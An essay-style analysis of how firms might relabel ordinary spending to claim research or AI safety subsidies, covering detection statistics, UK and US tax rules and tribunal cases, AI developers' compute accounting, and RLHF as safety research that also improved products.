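A hypothetical example shows what such scores are good for. Of 1,000 claims, 300 contain no research. The model flags 80 percent of these, or 240, but also 15 percent of the other 700, or 105. That makes 345 flagged claims, of which 70 percent contain no research, so an officer who checks flagged claims finds a bad one more than twice as often as an officer who checks at random. An economist can also use the flags to estimate the overall rate. If a share *m* of claims is flagged, the true share without research is

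(*m* − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15)

which for *m* = 0.345 gives 0.30.

The calculation fails if firms write better descriptions. Suppose they use a language model to rewrite their claims, and the tax authority's model now flags only 40 percent of the claims without research. It flags 225 claims in all, and the formula gives a relabeling rate of about 12 percent. Relabeling would appear to have fallen by more than half, even though firms had changed only their descriptions. The authority would have to keep auditing random claims to find out how often its model is wrong.

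Transaction records are harder to alter because the other party has a copy, but they expose invented expenses better than relabeled ones. Chen and colleagues note that relabeled administrative expenses may be hard to spot in any given audit.

The dates of accounting entries could help reveal relabeling. Chen and colleagues suggest that a firm may relabel because its sales turn out higher than it expected. Suppose a firm planned on sales of 300 million yuan and research spending of 9 million, exactly the 3 percent it needs for the lower tax rate. If sales reach 320 million, it needs 9.6 million of research, and by December it is too late to do much more. If the firm then moves 600,000 yuan of salaries and travel into its research account in the last week of the year, its annual tax return would show only the final 9.6 million, but a dated ledger would show the transfer. The transfer could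 be an honest correction, but an auditor would know which entries to ask about.

### A handful of firms

Most of these methods detect relabeling on average across many firms. The Chinese study had records for about 300,000 firms a year, and the British patent study had 5,888 firms. If a government subsidized AI safety work, a few large developers would probably receive most of the money. Large firms also account for the overwhelming majority of claims for ordinary research credits, according to Coughter's summary of research on refundable credits.

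Relabeling is hard to detect in an average over few firms, because each firm's spending also changes for other reasons. Suppose a typical developer's non-safety spending rises or falls by 20 percent a year for reasons unrelated to any subsidy, and relabeling lowers it by 5 percent. The noise in an average over *n* independent firms is 20/√*n* percent. With 2,500 firms, the noise is 0.4 percent, so the drop is obvious. With five firms, it is about 9 percent, so even a 15 percent drop could be chance. The noise would be larger in practice because AI developers respond to the same news and hire from each other.

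A sharp rule change would not help much with so few developers. If three of six developers qualified for a subsidy and reported the three largest increases in safety spending, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three developers from six. If all six qualified, there would be no developers left to compare them with. Bunching at a threshold would also be hard to detect, because a single developer that reports slightly more than the required amount may have planned to spend that much anyway.

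Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling within one developer instead of across developers, since a single company may have thousands of employees and projects. Suppose an auditor draws 200 claimed safety expenses at random, with larger expenses more likely to be chosen, and finds that 50 were not safety work. The auditor can then estimate that about 25 percent of the claimed spending was relabeled, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The estimate covers only that company, but it requires no comparison group. The auditor must still be able to tell safety work from other work, which depends more on how safety work is defined than on statistics.

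Relabeling can also show up in the records of individual employees. If a developer's reported safety staff triples in the quarter a subsidy begins, an auditor can check where the new members worked the month before. Those who kept the same manager, project and tasks were probably only relabeled. Records that predate the subsidy, such as job advertisements and project plans, would be the best evidence, because nobody had a reason to write them for a tax claim. But a developer could relabel early, while lawmakers were still debating the subsidy, so the auditor would have to look further back than the start date.

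Outside contracts would still leave a second set of records, and a company that doubted its own claim might have to record a liability for it. Experts could also read a developer's published safety papers individually, which they could never do for the research of thousands of pump makers. But only the papers and listed companies' total liabilities for uncertain tax benefits would be public, so an outside economist would have little else to work with. A tax authority could demand the payroll and project records.

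## Whether software and machine learning engineering counts as research

Payroll and project records can show what an engineer worked on, but an auditor still has to decide whether the work was research. This is difficult for software because almost every project involves uncertainty, and known methods resolve most of it. For example, a programmer whose web page loads slowly on some phones doesn't know at first what the cause is or how long the repair will take, but she fixes it by searching the web, running some tests and asking a colleague.

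Machine learning adds another difficulty, because even routine work looks like an experiment. Engineers can't know exactly how well a model will perform until they train it, so they try several settings, measure the results and keep the best. They end up with a hypothesis, a test and a table of results whether or not they have learned anything other engineers didn't already know.

HMRC's *CIRD81960*, a guidance page on software, notes that software companies often use the term "research and development" and cautions against assuming that a project with that name meets the legal definition. A company can therefore make a wrong claim just by using the term as its engineers do.

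### What the law asks for

The British guidelines, which HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023) reproduces, require a project to seek an advance in the overall knowledge or capability of a field, not just in the company's own. A retailer that builds its first recommendation engine from published methods may learn a great deal, but the work doesn't qualify because it doesn't advance the field.

The project must also involve an uncertainty that a "competent professional" in the field could not readily resolve from public knowledge. Assembling programs in an established pattern fails this test. Combining standard parts can pass only if a professional couldn't readily work out how to make them function together. A failed attempt still counts, as it does under the OECD's definition.

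In Britain, a company can get tax relief even for repeating work that a rival has already done, provided the rival kept the details secret. This could matter a good deal in AI, where developers often don't publish their training methods. A developer that independently rediscovers a competitor's method can qualify, although the world may gain little from it.

What qualifies also changes over time. HMRC warns that software projects that met the definition in earlier years may no longer meet it, because solutions have since become available. In 2018, adapting a language model to a new task was a subject of research papers. An engineer can now do it with a public software library. A company that copies its old project description into a new claim may therefore be relabeling routine work without noticing.

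American law is looser in that it doesn't require a firm to go beyond what skilled professionals in the field commonly know. Under its regulations, the question is whether the information available to the firm already settled how to develop or design the product. The firm must still pass the rest of the four-part test, including the process of experimentation.

The United States is stricter about software that a firm builds for its own administration, such as payroll or accounting. Besides the ordinary test, this software has to pass three more:

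- It must be innovative, in that it would cut costs, raise speed or bring some other measurable improvement that is substantial and economically significant.
- It must be economically risky. The firm has to commit substantial resources, and technical risk has to make it substantially uncertain that the firm will recover them within a reasonable time.
- The firm must be unable to buy software that would do the job without modifications that are themselves innovative and risky.

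A company that builds an AI system to process its employees' expense claims gets no credit if a supplier already sells a suitable system, even if the project involves real experiments. The three extra tests don't apply to software that a company sells, that lets customers look up data or start transactions, or that is for use in the company's own qualified research. Only the ordinary test therefore applies to most of an AI developer's products and research tools.

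The American rules for deductions use a much broader definition, which treats all spending on software development as research, including the routine parts. So an American company can correctly report its entire software development budget as research in one part of its tax return and claim the credit on a tenth of it in another. The broader definition also made it harder for software companies than for other firms to avoid the delayed deductions of 2022 to 2024 by calling their engineering routine.

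### A publisher and an identity checker

Two British tribunal decisions from 2024 had opposite outcomes, largely because of who gave evidence.

Flame Tree Publishing turned its old music guides and encyclopaedias into a searchable online archive. Its accountants filed its tax return for the year to June 2018 without mentioning research. A banking contact then referred the owner to a claims adviser, and the company amended the return to claim £205,111 of research spending on seven projects, one of which concerned foiled notebooks. The amendment reduced its tax by £50,662. According to the First-tier Tribunal's *Flame Tree Publishing Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the owner and the adviser had agreed in conversation how much time each employee spent on research. They put the owner at 50 percent, the art director at 30 and the project editors at between 20 and 40. This came to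 24.15 percent of all staff costs, so they claimed the same share of the company's travel, entertaining, utilities and software costs.

The tribunal, the first court to hear British tax appeals, rejected the claim because neither of the company's witnesses was a competent professional in software. The owner had a degree in English literature and described himself as a business owner who read a lot about computing. When the judges asked whether other businesses had already used the same audio format in a similar way, he said "probably". The production manager had no programming skills and could not remember how long he had spent on the project. The judges also found no evidence to support the costs.

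An outside web developer had done all the programming, but the company claimed none of the developer's fees. It claimed for its editors instead, leaving out the people most likely to have done research. The tribunal could not say whether the developer's work would have qualified, because nobody from the developer gave evidence. It considered both witnesses honest and did not rule on whether the company had been careless.

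Get Onbord had built an AI system that checked the identity and risk of new customers for financial firms, without a person validating each step. HMRC agreed that the work was impressive but argued that a professional could readily have worked it out. HMRC also objected to the company's use of existing open-source code. The tribunal rejected this because almost all software includes existing code, and no software project could qualify if every component had to be new.

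The company's main witness was a former director who had spent more than 25 years building models for investment banks. He had no formal software qualifications, but he had written code himself and knew what existing software could do. ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024) reports that the tribunal accepted him as a competent professional. The HMRC officer had no technology experience, had never handled a software claim and didn't know the credentials of the in-house specialists who had advised him.

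The tribunal held that the company had produced enough evidence to require an answer, and HMRC had answered mostly with assertions. Greene and Bud (2024), two tax litigators, see the ruling as a check on officers who keep asking for more proof without explaining what is wrong. But the ruling is weaker support for AI claims than it might appear, because the judges heard a knowledgeable witness for the company and no technical evidence from HMRC. A good expert for HMRC might have persuaded them that the system was routine. Decisions at this level also don't bind later tribunals.

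A later case suggests that mentioning AI does little to help a claim without a witness who can explain the work. Beer Express, a drinks wholesaler in the north of England, claimed for four projects over two years, including stock-control software with "AI-enabled forecasting" and a project that was largely the rebranding of a lager. The firm that wrote the claims collected the refund, took its fee and later could not be reached. In *Beer Express Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal described the owner as truthful, but he couldn't say whether the software was "any better than the next guy". The former shareholder who had worked on it had retired to India and did not testify. The judges gave the written reports no weight.

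That ruling establishes only that the company failed to prove its forecasting software was not routine. The accountancy firm Menzies observes that software made to order for one company may still apply existing technology routinely. HMRC also won a software case against Tills Plus in the same month as it lost to Get Onbord, according to ABGI UK's *A Tale of Two Software R&D Tribunals* (2024).

All of these cases reached a judge, but tax officers decide most claims, with limited technical help. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) record a participant at a March 2026 meeting saying that officers wait three to four months for advice from HMRC's computer specialists. The minutes contain no objection to this figure and acknowledge that the specialists' capacity is limited. HMRC's panel of outside experts covers AI but doesn't advise on individual claims.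 A routine AI project with a well-written description therefore has a fair chance of passing, and a company doing real research may have to explain it several times.

### Sorting one team's work

Suppose a British company sells insurers an AI assistant that answers questions about their policies. The table classifies the team's work under the British test. No tribunal has ruled on such a list, so its classifications are judgments based on the guidelines and HMRC's advice about software.

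| Task | Likely to qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a new training method | Likely | The team tries to teach the model new policies without making it forget old ones, a problem on which researchers still publish papers. |
| Fine-tuning with standard tools | Unlikely | The team trains an existing model further on 20,000 insurance documents, using a public library in the usual way. |
| Writing prompts | Unlikely | Staff reword the model's instructions until the answers are clear and polite. They rely on abilities the model already has. |
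| Labeling data | Doubtful | Marking answers as right or wrong is routine, but it can count if the new training method needs the labels. |
| Evaluation | Doubtful | Tests count if the results help to solve an open technical problem. Tests that confirm the finished product works do not. |
| Speeding up inference (running the trained model to answer users) | Doubtful | Switching on known optimizations doesn't count. A new algorithm that makes models much cheaper to run could. |
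| Integration with a customer's systems | Unlikely | Connecting the assistant to an insurer's database usually follows established patterns. |

The British guidelines list "fine-tuning" among minor improvements that don't resolve an uncertainty. The drafters meant small adjustments in general, not the further training of an AI model, so the list doesn't by itself exclude such training. If a team had to invent a way to fine-tune a model on far less data than anyone had managed before, that work could qualify, but most teams use established methods.

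Whether data labeling counts as research can depend more on its purpose than on the task itself. The guidelines give the example of a drug company that searches for new molecules by running a routine computer program. The search is research because it helps resolve a scientific uncertainty. By the same reasoning, the insurance team can claim for routine labeling if the labels are for the new training method but not if they are for the standard fine-tuning, even though an auditor watching the labelers would see no difference.

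Evaluation has a similar problem, because the same test can serve both purposes. The team might run 1,000 insurance questions through the model every night. In March it uses the results to find out why the new training method fails, and in June it uses the same questions to confirm that the product is ready to sell. HMRC's guidance would allow the March tests and exclude the June ones, but on many nights the team may not know which purpose a test will serve.

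Adding insurance knowledge to the assistant wouldn't make the work research either. KPMG's *UK* (2026) reports that a tribunal refused relief to M&C Educational Training Services, which taught metallurgy through an online platform. The company spread existing knowledge about metals and did not seek to add to it. Improving the technology that delivers the knowledge could qualify, but the insurance team would have to show what it had improved.

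Standard fine-tuning has a better chance of qualifying under the American test, though it is still doubtful. The team doesn't have to advance the field, so the work might qualify if the team didn't know which design would work and systematically compared several. Integration remains unlikely to qualify because the credit excludes adapting an existing product to one customer's needs.

The doubtful tasks can make up a large part of the budget. Suppose the team costs £1 million a year, divided as follows:

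- £100,000 for the new training method
- £450,000 for labeling, evaluation and faster inference
- £450,000 for fine-tuning, prompts and integration

A cautious company would claim £100,000 and, if it made no profit, receive about £16,200 under the merged British credit. An aggressive one would add all the doubtful work, claim £550,000 and receive about £89,100. If half of the doubtful work was research, the correct claim would be £325,000. About 41 percent of the aggressive claim would then be relabeled ordinary spending, even though the company had not described any prompts or customer installations as research.

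Software teams keep unusually good records. A code repository shows who changed what and when, and engineers often log the settings, date and result of each training run. Like the feed recipes in the American poultry case, these records come from people who needed them for their work. A log can prove that a team ran 40 experiments in March, but to judge whether a competent professional could have predicted the results, an auditor would also need to know what other engineers knew at the time.

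### Computing and data

After identifying its research, a company must work out which costs the incentive covers. The British statute quoted in the Flame Tree decision lists staff, software, data licences, cloud computing services, consumable items and workers from outside suppliers. Data licences and cloud computing qualify only for accounting periods starting from April 2023. In both countries, a company can claim only the share of a cost that relates to research.

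| Cost | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay | Qualifies for time spent on research | Qualifies for time spent on research |
| Rented computing for experiments | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Rented computing to serve customers | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| Data licence for training a model | Qualifies if the training is research | Generally does not qualify |
| Computers the company buys | Not covered by the credit | Do not qualify |
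| Subscription to an AI coding agent | Probably qualifies for research use | Unclear |

The difference over data comes from the American definition of supplies, which covers only tangible property. A licence to use an insurer's archive of old claims therefore does not count as a supply, even if the archive is essential to an experiment. American law has a separate category for payments to use someone else's computers in qualified research, and cloud computing for experiments fits it well.

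Purchased computers are outside the American credit because they are depreciable, meaning that the firm deducts their cost over time as they lose value. British companies likewise deduct the cost of purchased computers under separate rules for capital spending. So if two developers run the same experiment, the one that rents its chips can claim the rent, while the one that owns them can't claim the purchase price. Their reported research spending would differ even though their research was identical. (How companies show these costs in their published accounts is a separate question.)

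Cloud computing is also a tempting cost to relabel. If the insurance company rents the same machines for experiments and for answering customers, one invoice may cover both. Relabeling another £100,000 of this spending as research would bring a loss-making company about £16,200, and no employee would be there to contradict the claim. The provider's usage records would help an auditor if the company had kept separate accounts for the two purposes, but many machines do both in a single day.

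### When AI agents write the code

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with limited human help, make these rules harder to apply. ABGI UK's *AI, Low Code and R&D Tax Relief* (2026) reports that clients have asked whether their research still qualifies if they use the same AI tools as everyone else. Under the British guidelines, the answer should depend on the problem, not the tool. A team can pursue a new training method with a standard coding agent, just as a drug company can search for molecules with a routine program.

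But agents may make it harder to show that a problem was difficult. If an ordinary engineer can give an agent a one-line request and get a working solution the same afternoon, the engineer could probably have resolved the uncertainty readily. As agents improve, more projects will fail the British test for this reason. The test is less clear when an agent finds something that no professional knew. The result may advance the field, but a professional with the agent could obtain it easily, and the guidelines do not specify which tools a competent professional may use.

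A company might also ask a language model what was already known before a project started. When asked at the March 2026 meeting whether it would expect such a search as evidence, HMRC replied that it expects a clear description of existing knowledge but doesn't require any particular method. A search made during a later audit would be poor evidence, because the model may have been trained on the solution after the company finished its work.

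Agents also change which costs a company can claim. A company whose four engineers each earn $150,000 a year and spend all their time on qualifying research has $600,000 of qualifying wages. If one engineer and a set of agents costing $100,000 a year can do the same research, qualifying wages fall to $150,000. The agents' fees aren't wages, because agents aren't employees, and they aren't tangible supplies. The company might argue that it is paying to use the provider's computers, but a subscription also pays for the model, and the American category for rented computers has no rule for how to treat that part. The rules for outside researchers don't fit well either, because the provider sells access to a tool and doesn't agree to carry out research.

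The company's qualifying expenditure would therefore fall from $600,000 to between $150,000 and $250,000. An economist who measured research by reported spending would see a drop of more than half, even though the company did the same amount of research.

In the UK, agent fees could probably qualify as software or cloud computing, but a company with few employees may be limited by the payroll cap, which is generally £20,000 plus three times the company's payroll taxes. Suppose a loss-making company has two employees, pays £35,000 in payroll taxes and spends £1 million on qualifying research, mostly cloud computing and agents. The merged credit would be worth about £162,000, but the cap would reduce the cash payment to roughly £125,000. Some companies are exempt, for example if their own employees create valuable intellectual property. But on a tax return, a company whose agents do most of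 the research can look very similar to the thinly staffed claimants that the cap targets.

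## How AI companies classify computing costs in their accounts

AI developers also report their computing costs to investors, under accounting rules that differ from tax law. Compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models, is often their largest expense. When a company uses the same rented machines to train models and to serve customers, it has to decide how much of the rent to report as research. The decision changes its reported research spending and its apparent profit on each sale, but not the rent it pays.

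### Where compute can appear

AI companies normally record the cost of training runs and experiments as research and development. The cost of running models for paying customers goes under cost of revenue, which is the cost of delivering what the company sells. Investors use this figure to calculate gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after subtracting cost of revenue. Companies can record compute for a free version of a chatbot under sales and marketing, on the reasoning that free users may later pay. They can also capitalize a cost, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the expense over later years.

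American accounting rules (US GAAP) generally require companies to deduct research and development costs from profit in the year they arise, and to disclose the total. Research doesn't include quality control during commercial production, routine improvements to an existing product, or changes for a single customer. If a cost covers both research and other activities, the company must allocate it reasonably, but the rules prescribe no formula. The rules also don't fully define cost of revenue, so companies mostly follow their industry's practice.

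A company capitalizes the chips it buys if it can use them for something else once the research ends. It then divides each year's depreciation among the activities that used the chips. GAAP has separate rules for software, under which a company capitalizes some development costs once a project has passed an early stage. Standard-setters wrote those rules with conventional programs in mind, so how they apply to the cost of a training run is debatable.

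The rules differ under international standards (IFRS), which most large economies outside the United States use in some form. A company must expense research but capitalize development once it can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and will probably bring in money. A developer can reasonably argue that nobody knows how good a model will be until training ends, and so expense the whole run. If it capitalizes the run instead, a tax inspector could cite that decision as evidence against a claim that the same run faced serious technical uncertainty.

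Part of a rental bill can also be recorded outside both research and cost of revenue. IFRS treats most long equipment leases as a form of borrowing, so the company reports depreciation and interest instead of rent, and the interest appears further down the accounts. GAAP does this only for some leases. The sums can be large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has five-year leases on AI chips with rent of about $161.2 billion before interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

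### One bill, four sets of accounts

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and its only cost is 120 spent on compute. It could report the same spending in at least four ways.

| How the firm reports its compute | Research | Cost of revenue | Sales and marketing | Asset | Gross margin | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half research, half cost of revenue | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40% | −20 |
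| Moves 30 from cost of revenue to research | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70% | −20 |
| Moves 30 from cost of revenue to sales and marketing | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70% | −20 |
| Capitalizes 30 of its research | 30 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 40% | +10 |

If the firm moves 30 from cost of revenue to research, its reported research rises by 50 percent and its gross margin rises from 40 to 70 percent. It still loses 20, and it has neither trained anything new nor served its customers more cheaply. Moving the 30 to sales and marketing raises the margin by the same amount but leaves reported research unchanged. Capitalizing 30 of research turns this year's loss into a profit, but the firm has to report the cost later. If it spreads the 30 over the three years after it releases the model, its expenses rise by 10 in each year, usually in cost of revenue.

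An AI developer has a reason to classify compute as research even without a subsidy, because investors like high gross margins. When Anthropic reported a margin of 85 percent, Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, called it one of the two most striking items in the company's filing. If a government also paid a 20 percent credit on all research spending in the accounts, the firm in the table would receive an additional 6 for reclassifying its 30 of compute as research.

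This relabeling would be harder to detect than the relabeling in China, which showed up as an unexplained drop in other administrative expenses. If an AI developer counted the cost of answering customers as research, its reported cost of revenue would fall, but investors already expect that as models become cheaper to run. An auditor could compare the reported cost with the amount of work the models did for customers, but outsiders seldom have that figure.

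### What companies have disclosed

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sold shares in Hong Kong, report spending far more on research than they earn in revenue. According to figures from Zhipu's prospectus in GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025), the company had revenue of 312.4 million yuan in 2024 and research expenses of about 2.2 billion, seven times as much. Its research expenses in 2022 were 84.4 million. Caixin Global (2025) attributes Zhipu's loss in the first half of 2025 to high development costs, especially for computing power. Taibo reports that MiniMax's research spending rose 34 percent to $253 million in 2025, mainly because it bought more cloud services for training.

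Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, made much more detail public in October 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It reported $2.38 billion in costs for serving customers, so serving accounted for at most 27 percent of that spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

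OpenAI filed for a share sale in June 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that the filing was confidential. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027. The best evidence is OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that the journalist Ed Zitron published figures from these accounts and the Financial Times verified them. TechSpot reports research expenses of $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, and cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, up from $2.65 billion.

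The table shows how much each company's margin depends on the boundary between research cost and cost of revenue. The last column shows the calculated effect of moving a tenth of the research cost into cost of revenue. Anthropic's research figures are minimum estimates for compute alone. Companies' half-year figures are normally unaudited.

| Company and period | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Research | Gross margin | Margin after moving a tenth of research |
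|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 million | $59 million | $253 million | 25% | −7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $7.5 billion | $19.18 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.02 billion | $1.20 billion | 12% | 2% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $2.38 billion | $5.93 billion | 85% | 82% |

MiniMax reports a gross profit, but it spends so much more on research than it earns that moving a modest share of that spending into cost of sales would turn the profit into a loss. Anthropic's margin was almost as sensitive to classification in early 2025, but it is now fairly robust because revenue has grown faster than compute costs. If Anthropic had assigned 44 percent of its compute costs to serving customers, as it did a year earlier, its 2026 margin would still have been about 76 percent. Most of the improvement is therefore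 real, however the company divides its compute. The research figure is more sensitive, since using the 44 percent share would have moved about $1.5 billion out of research and the other expense lines.

### Estimates of OpenAI's compute

The accounts combine salaries and compute under research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how OpenAI's compute spending divides by purpose. According to Epoch AI, the press reports behind its 2024 figures put training at $3 billion and inference at $1.8 billion, plus $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI itself estimates that all research and development compute that year came to about $5 billion, which would be nearly three-quarters of the total.

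Epoch AI cited a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. The leaked accounts show that OpenAI paid $10.59 billion in research spending to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. Another $6.1 billion, about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, also went to Microsoft. These payments total $16.7 billion. Epoch AI implies a similar compute budget for 2025, because it describes OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 as roughly triple the year before.

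If all the money paid to Microsoft was for compute, about 64 percent of it went to research, close to Anthropic's share a year later. But some of it may have paid for other things, such as Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI also bought compute elsewhere. The agreement between the totals supports the figure for how much OpenAI spent, but it is weaker evidence for the split between research and other uses, because OpenAI's own accountants decided how to classify each payment.

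### Costs that fit more than one line

A company earns nothing directly from someone who uses its chatbot for free, so it can argue that the compute is a marketing cost. Others would say that free users receive the same service, so the compute belongs in cost of revenue. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's cost of revenue as covering paying customers and estimates that free access cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. It also notes that all three of the company's main expense lines include compute, which implies that free use is counted in sales and marketing. That line came to $3.17 billion, including $2.7 billion in higher fees to cloud companies that resell Claude, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*. Free use therefore probably cost less than $470 million. Counting it as cost of revenue would lower gross margin only from 85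 to about 83 percent.

Free use matters more at OpenAI, which has far more free users. PitchBook (2026) estimates that serving them costs about $2.9 billion and includes that cost in a gross margin of 33 percent. Epoch AI also counts free and paying users together. It estimates $4 billion of inference costs against $6 billion of revenue for August to December 2025, which gives the same margin. But the leaked accounts imply a margin of 43 percent for the year. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, more than the $7.5 billion total cost of revenue in the accounts. Either the outside estimates are too high or OpenAI reports some of its inference costs on another line. That line could plausibly be sales and marketing, because that expense grew about fivefold in 2025.

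When a developer keeps customers' conversations and later trains on them, the same computation has earned revenue and produced research data. The simplest treatment is to leave it all in cost of revenue, since the company had to answer the customer anyway. If the developer sends a tenth of its customers to an experimental model to see which answers they prefer, it could classify that tenth as research or as routine improvement of an existing product, which GAAP excludes from research and development. Some inference serves no customer. Developers have models write large amounts of text for training other models, and Epoch AI includes this in its estimate of research compute. An auditor who assumed that all training is research and all inference is cost of revenue would get these cases wrong.

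Accounting rules don't require research to succeed, so a failed training run is as much a research expense as a successful one. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generated data, basic research and other work, where it is hard to tell failures from useful tests. By that estimate, capitalizing only the final runs would have moved about a tenth of the spending out of OpenAI's research expenses for the year.

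Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's research spending as including any internal use of Claude. That is the right category when an engineer uses Claude to analyze an experiment. But when a salesperson uses it to write to a customer, counting the compute as research inflates the research figure. Anthropic gives no figure for internal use, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could grow quickly as agents take over more office work, because a salesperson's salary counts as a sales expense, while the compute that replaces her might count as research.

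**Reserved but idle capacity.** *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that Anthropic recognizes compute costs as the capacity becomes available and has to pay for much of it whether or not it uses it. A company in this position has to decide how to classify the cost of idle hours. Suppose the firm with revenue of 100 and compute costs of 120 uses 30 percent of its machine hours for customers and 50 percent for research, and leaves 20 percent idle. If it divides the idle hours in proportion to the others, cost of revenue is 45 and the gross margin is 55 percent. If it keeps the spare machines ready for busy periods and assigns all the idle hours to cost of revenue, the margin is 40 percent. If it assigns them all to research, the margin is 64 percent, and a fifth of its total compute bill is classified as research even though those machines were idle.

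Idle capacity has probably been small at Anthropic so far, because the company describes itself as short of compute, but that could change. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that an amended filing in November 2026 disclosed $895 billion of commitments through 2045, with almost $450 billion due by the end of 2030. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows. A company in that position could protect its margin by assigning the spare machines to research. If its researchers ran more experiments on them, the higher research figure would be correct, and logs of what each machine did would show it.

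### Research for investors and research for the tax office

The research expense in a company's accounts is rarely the amount on which it can claim a tax incentive. Accounts are meant to show investors what reduced the year's profit, so they include research in every country, regardless of who did it or how easy it was. Tax credits exclude much of that research, but under the broad American rules for deducting software costs, the tax figure can be larger than the research expense in the accounts.

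Suppose an American developer reports $90 million of research compute in its accounts, including $20 million of depreciation on chips it owns, $15 million for research teams abroad, and $25 million for routine fine-tuning and internal use. None of these three items would normally earn the American research credit, so at most $30 million qualifies. The accounts could still classify every item correctly. A government that based a subsidy on the accounts would therefore subsidize at least three times as much spending as one that used the existing credit rules.

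The two figures can be linked, however. Since 2017 the IRS has let some large companies calculate the credit by starting from the research expense in their audited accounts and subtracting the items that tax law excludes. This saves work for the companies and the IRS, but if a company has recorded ordinary salaries as research and nobody removes them, the error carries over into the credit.

Neither figure shows how much a company spends on safety, because the rules classify a cost by the activity it supports or by whether that activity counts as research, and safety work can be part of almost any activity. If a developer spends $10 million of compute on testing whether a new model deceives its users, the accounts include that money in the research total without showing it separately. A filter that screens customers' conversations for dangerous requests runs whenever the model does, so its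 compute probably belongs in cost of revenue. Pay for the people who investigate misuse may be on a third line. New American disclosure rules will require listed companies to show employee pay and depreciation within each main expense line for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, but they don't require a figure for rented compute or for safety.

A government that wanted to subsidize safety would have to ask companies for their safety spending, a figure their accountants have never had to produce. If it paid only for safety research, a developer would have a reason to move the compute used to run a safety filter from cost of revenue into research, which would also raise its gross margin.

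## Safety techniques that also improve the product

A developer could often claim a safety subsidy for product work without saying anything false, because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI worked on it as safety research, and the company later used it in its products.

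### How human feedback training works

A language model at first learns only to continue text. If someone types a question about resetting a router, the model may add three more questions, as if it were continuing a web page. RLHF usually turns such a model into an assistant in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train another model, called the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
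3. The developer adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started.

If the reward model gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers the answer with score *a* is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

For scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73 percent.

The same rater may choose a refusal over instructions for making a poison, and a clear summary over a muddled one. Both choices train the same reward model, so the developer pays once for an assistant that is both safer and more pleasant to use.

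### From safety research to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, mostly at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to get AI systems to do what people want was to have people judge their actions and train the systems on those judgments, an idea he had written about in 2015. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, partly because people find it hard to judge an action's consequences, and he wanted to build one of these versions so that researchers would work on the fixes.

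Christiano's team developed the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this work later moved to a separate team. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate that a reader quoted in the comments on Christiano's essay.

In the same discussion, a critic Christiano calls Oliver argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots by giving developers finer control over what a chatbot says, including on controversial subjects. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of it to RLHF.

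Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that other people would have adopted RLHF anyway. By the end, Christiano guessed that very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Oliver guessed eight to 16 weeks.

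Neither Christiano nor Oliver had a clean test of how much RLHF improved the product. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data. Oliver pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. He blamed the lack of RLHF, though the claim that Bing lacked it was an outsider's guess.

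The two agree that RLHF makes AI systems more useful, which matters more for a subsidy than the size of the effect. Christiano expects further improvements to do the same, and he says that research on RLHF is not automatically safety research. If a safety tax credit had existed in 2018, OpenAI could have claimed it for his team's salaries by describing the work truthfully.

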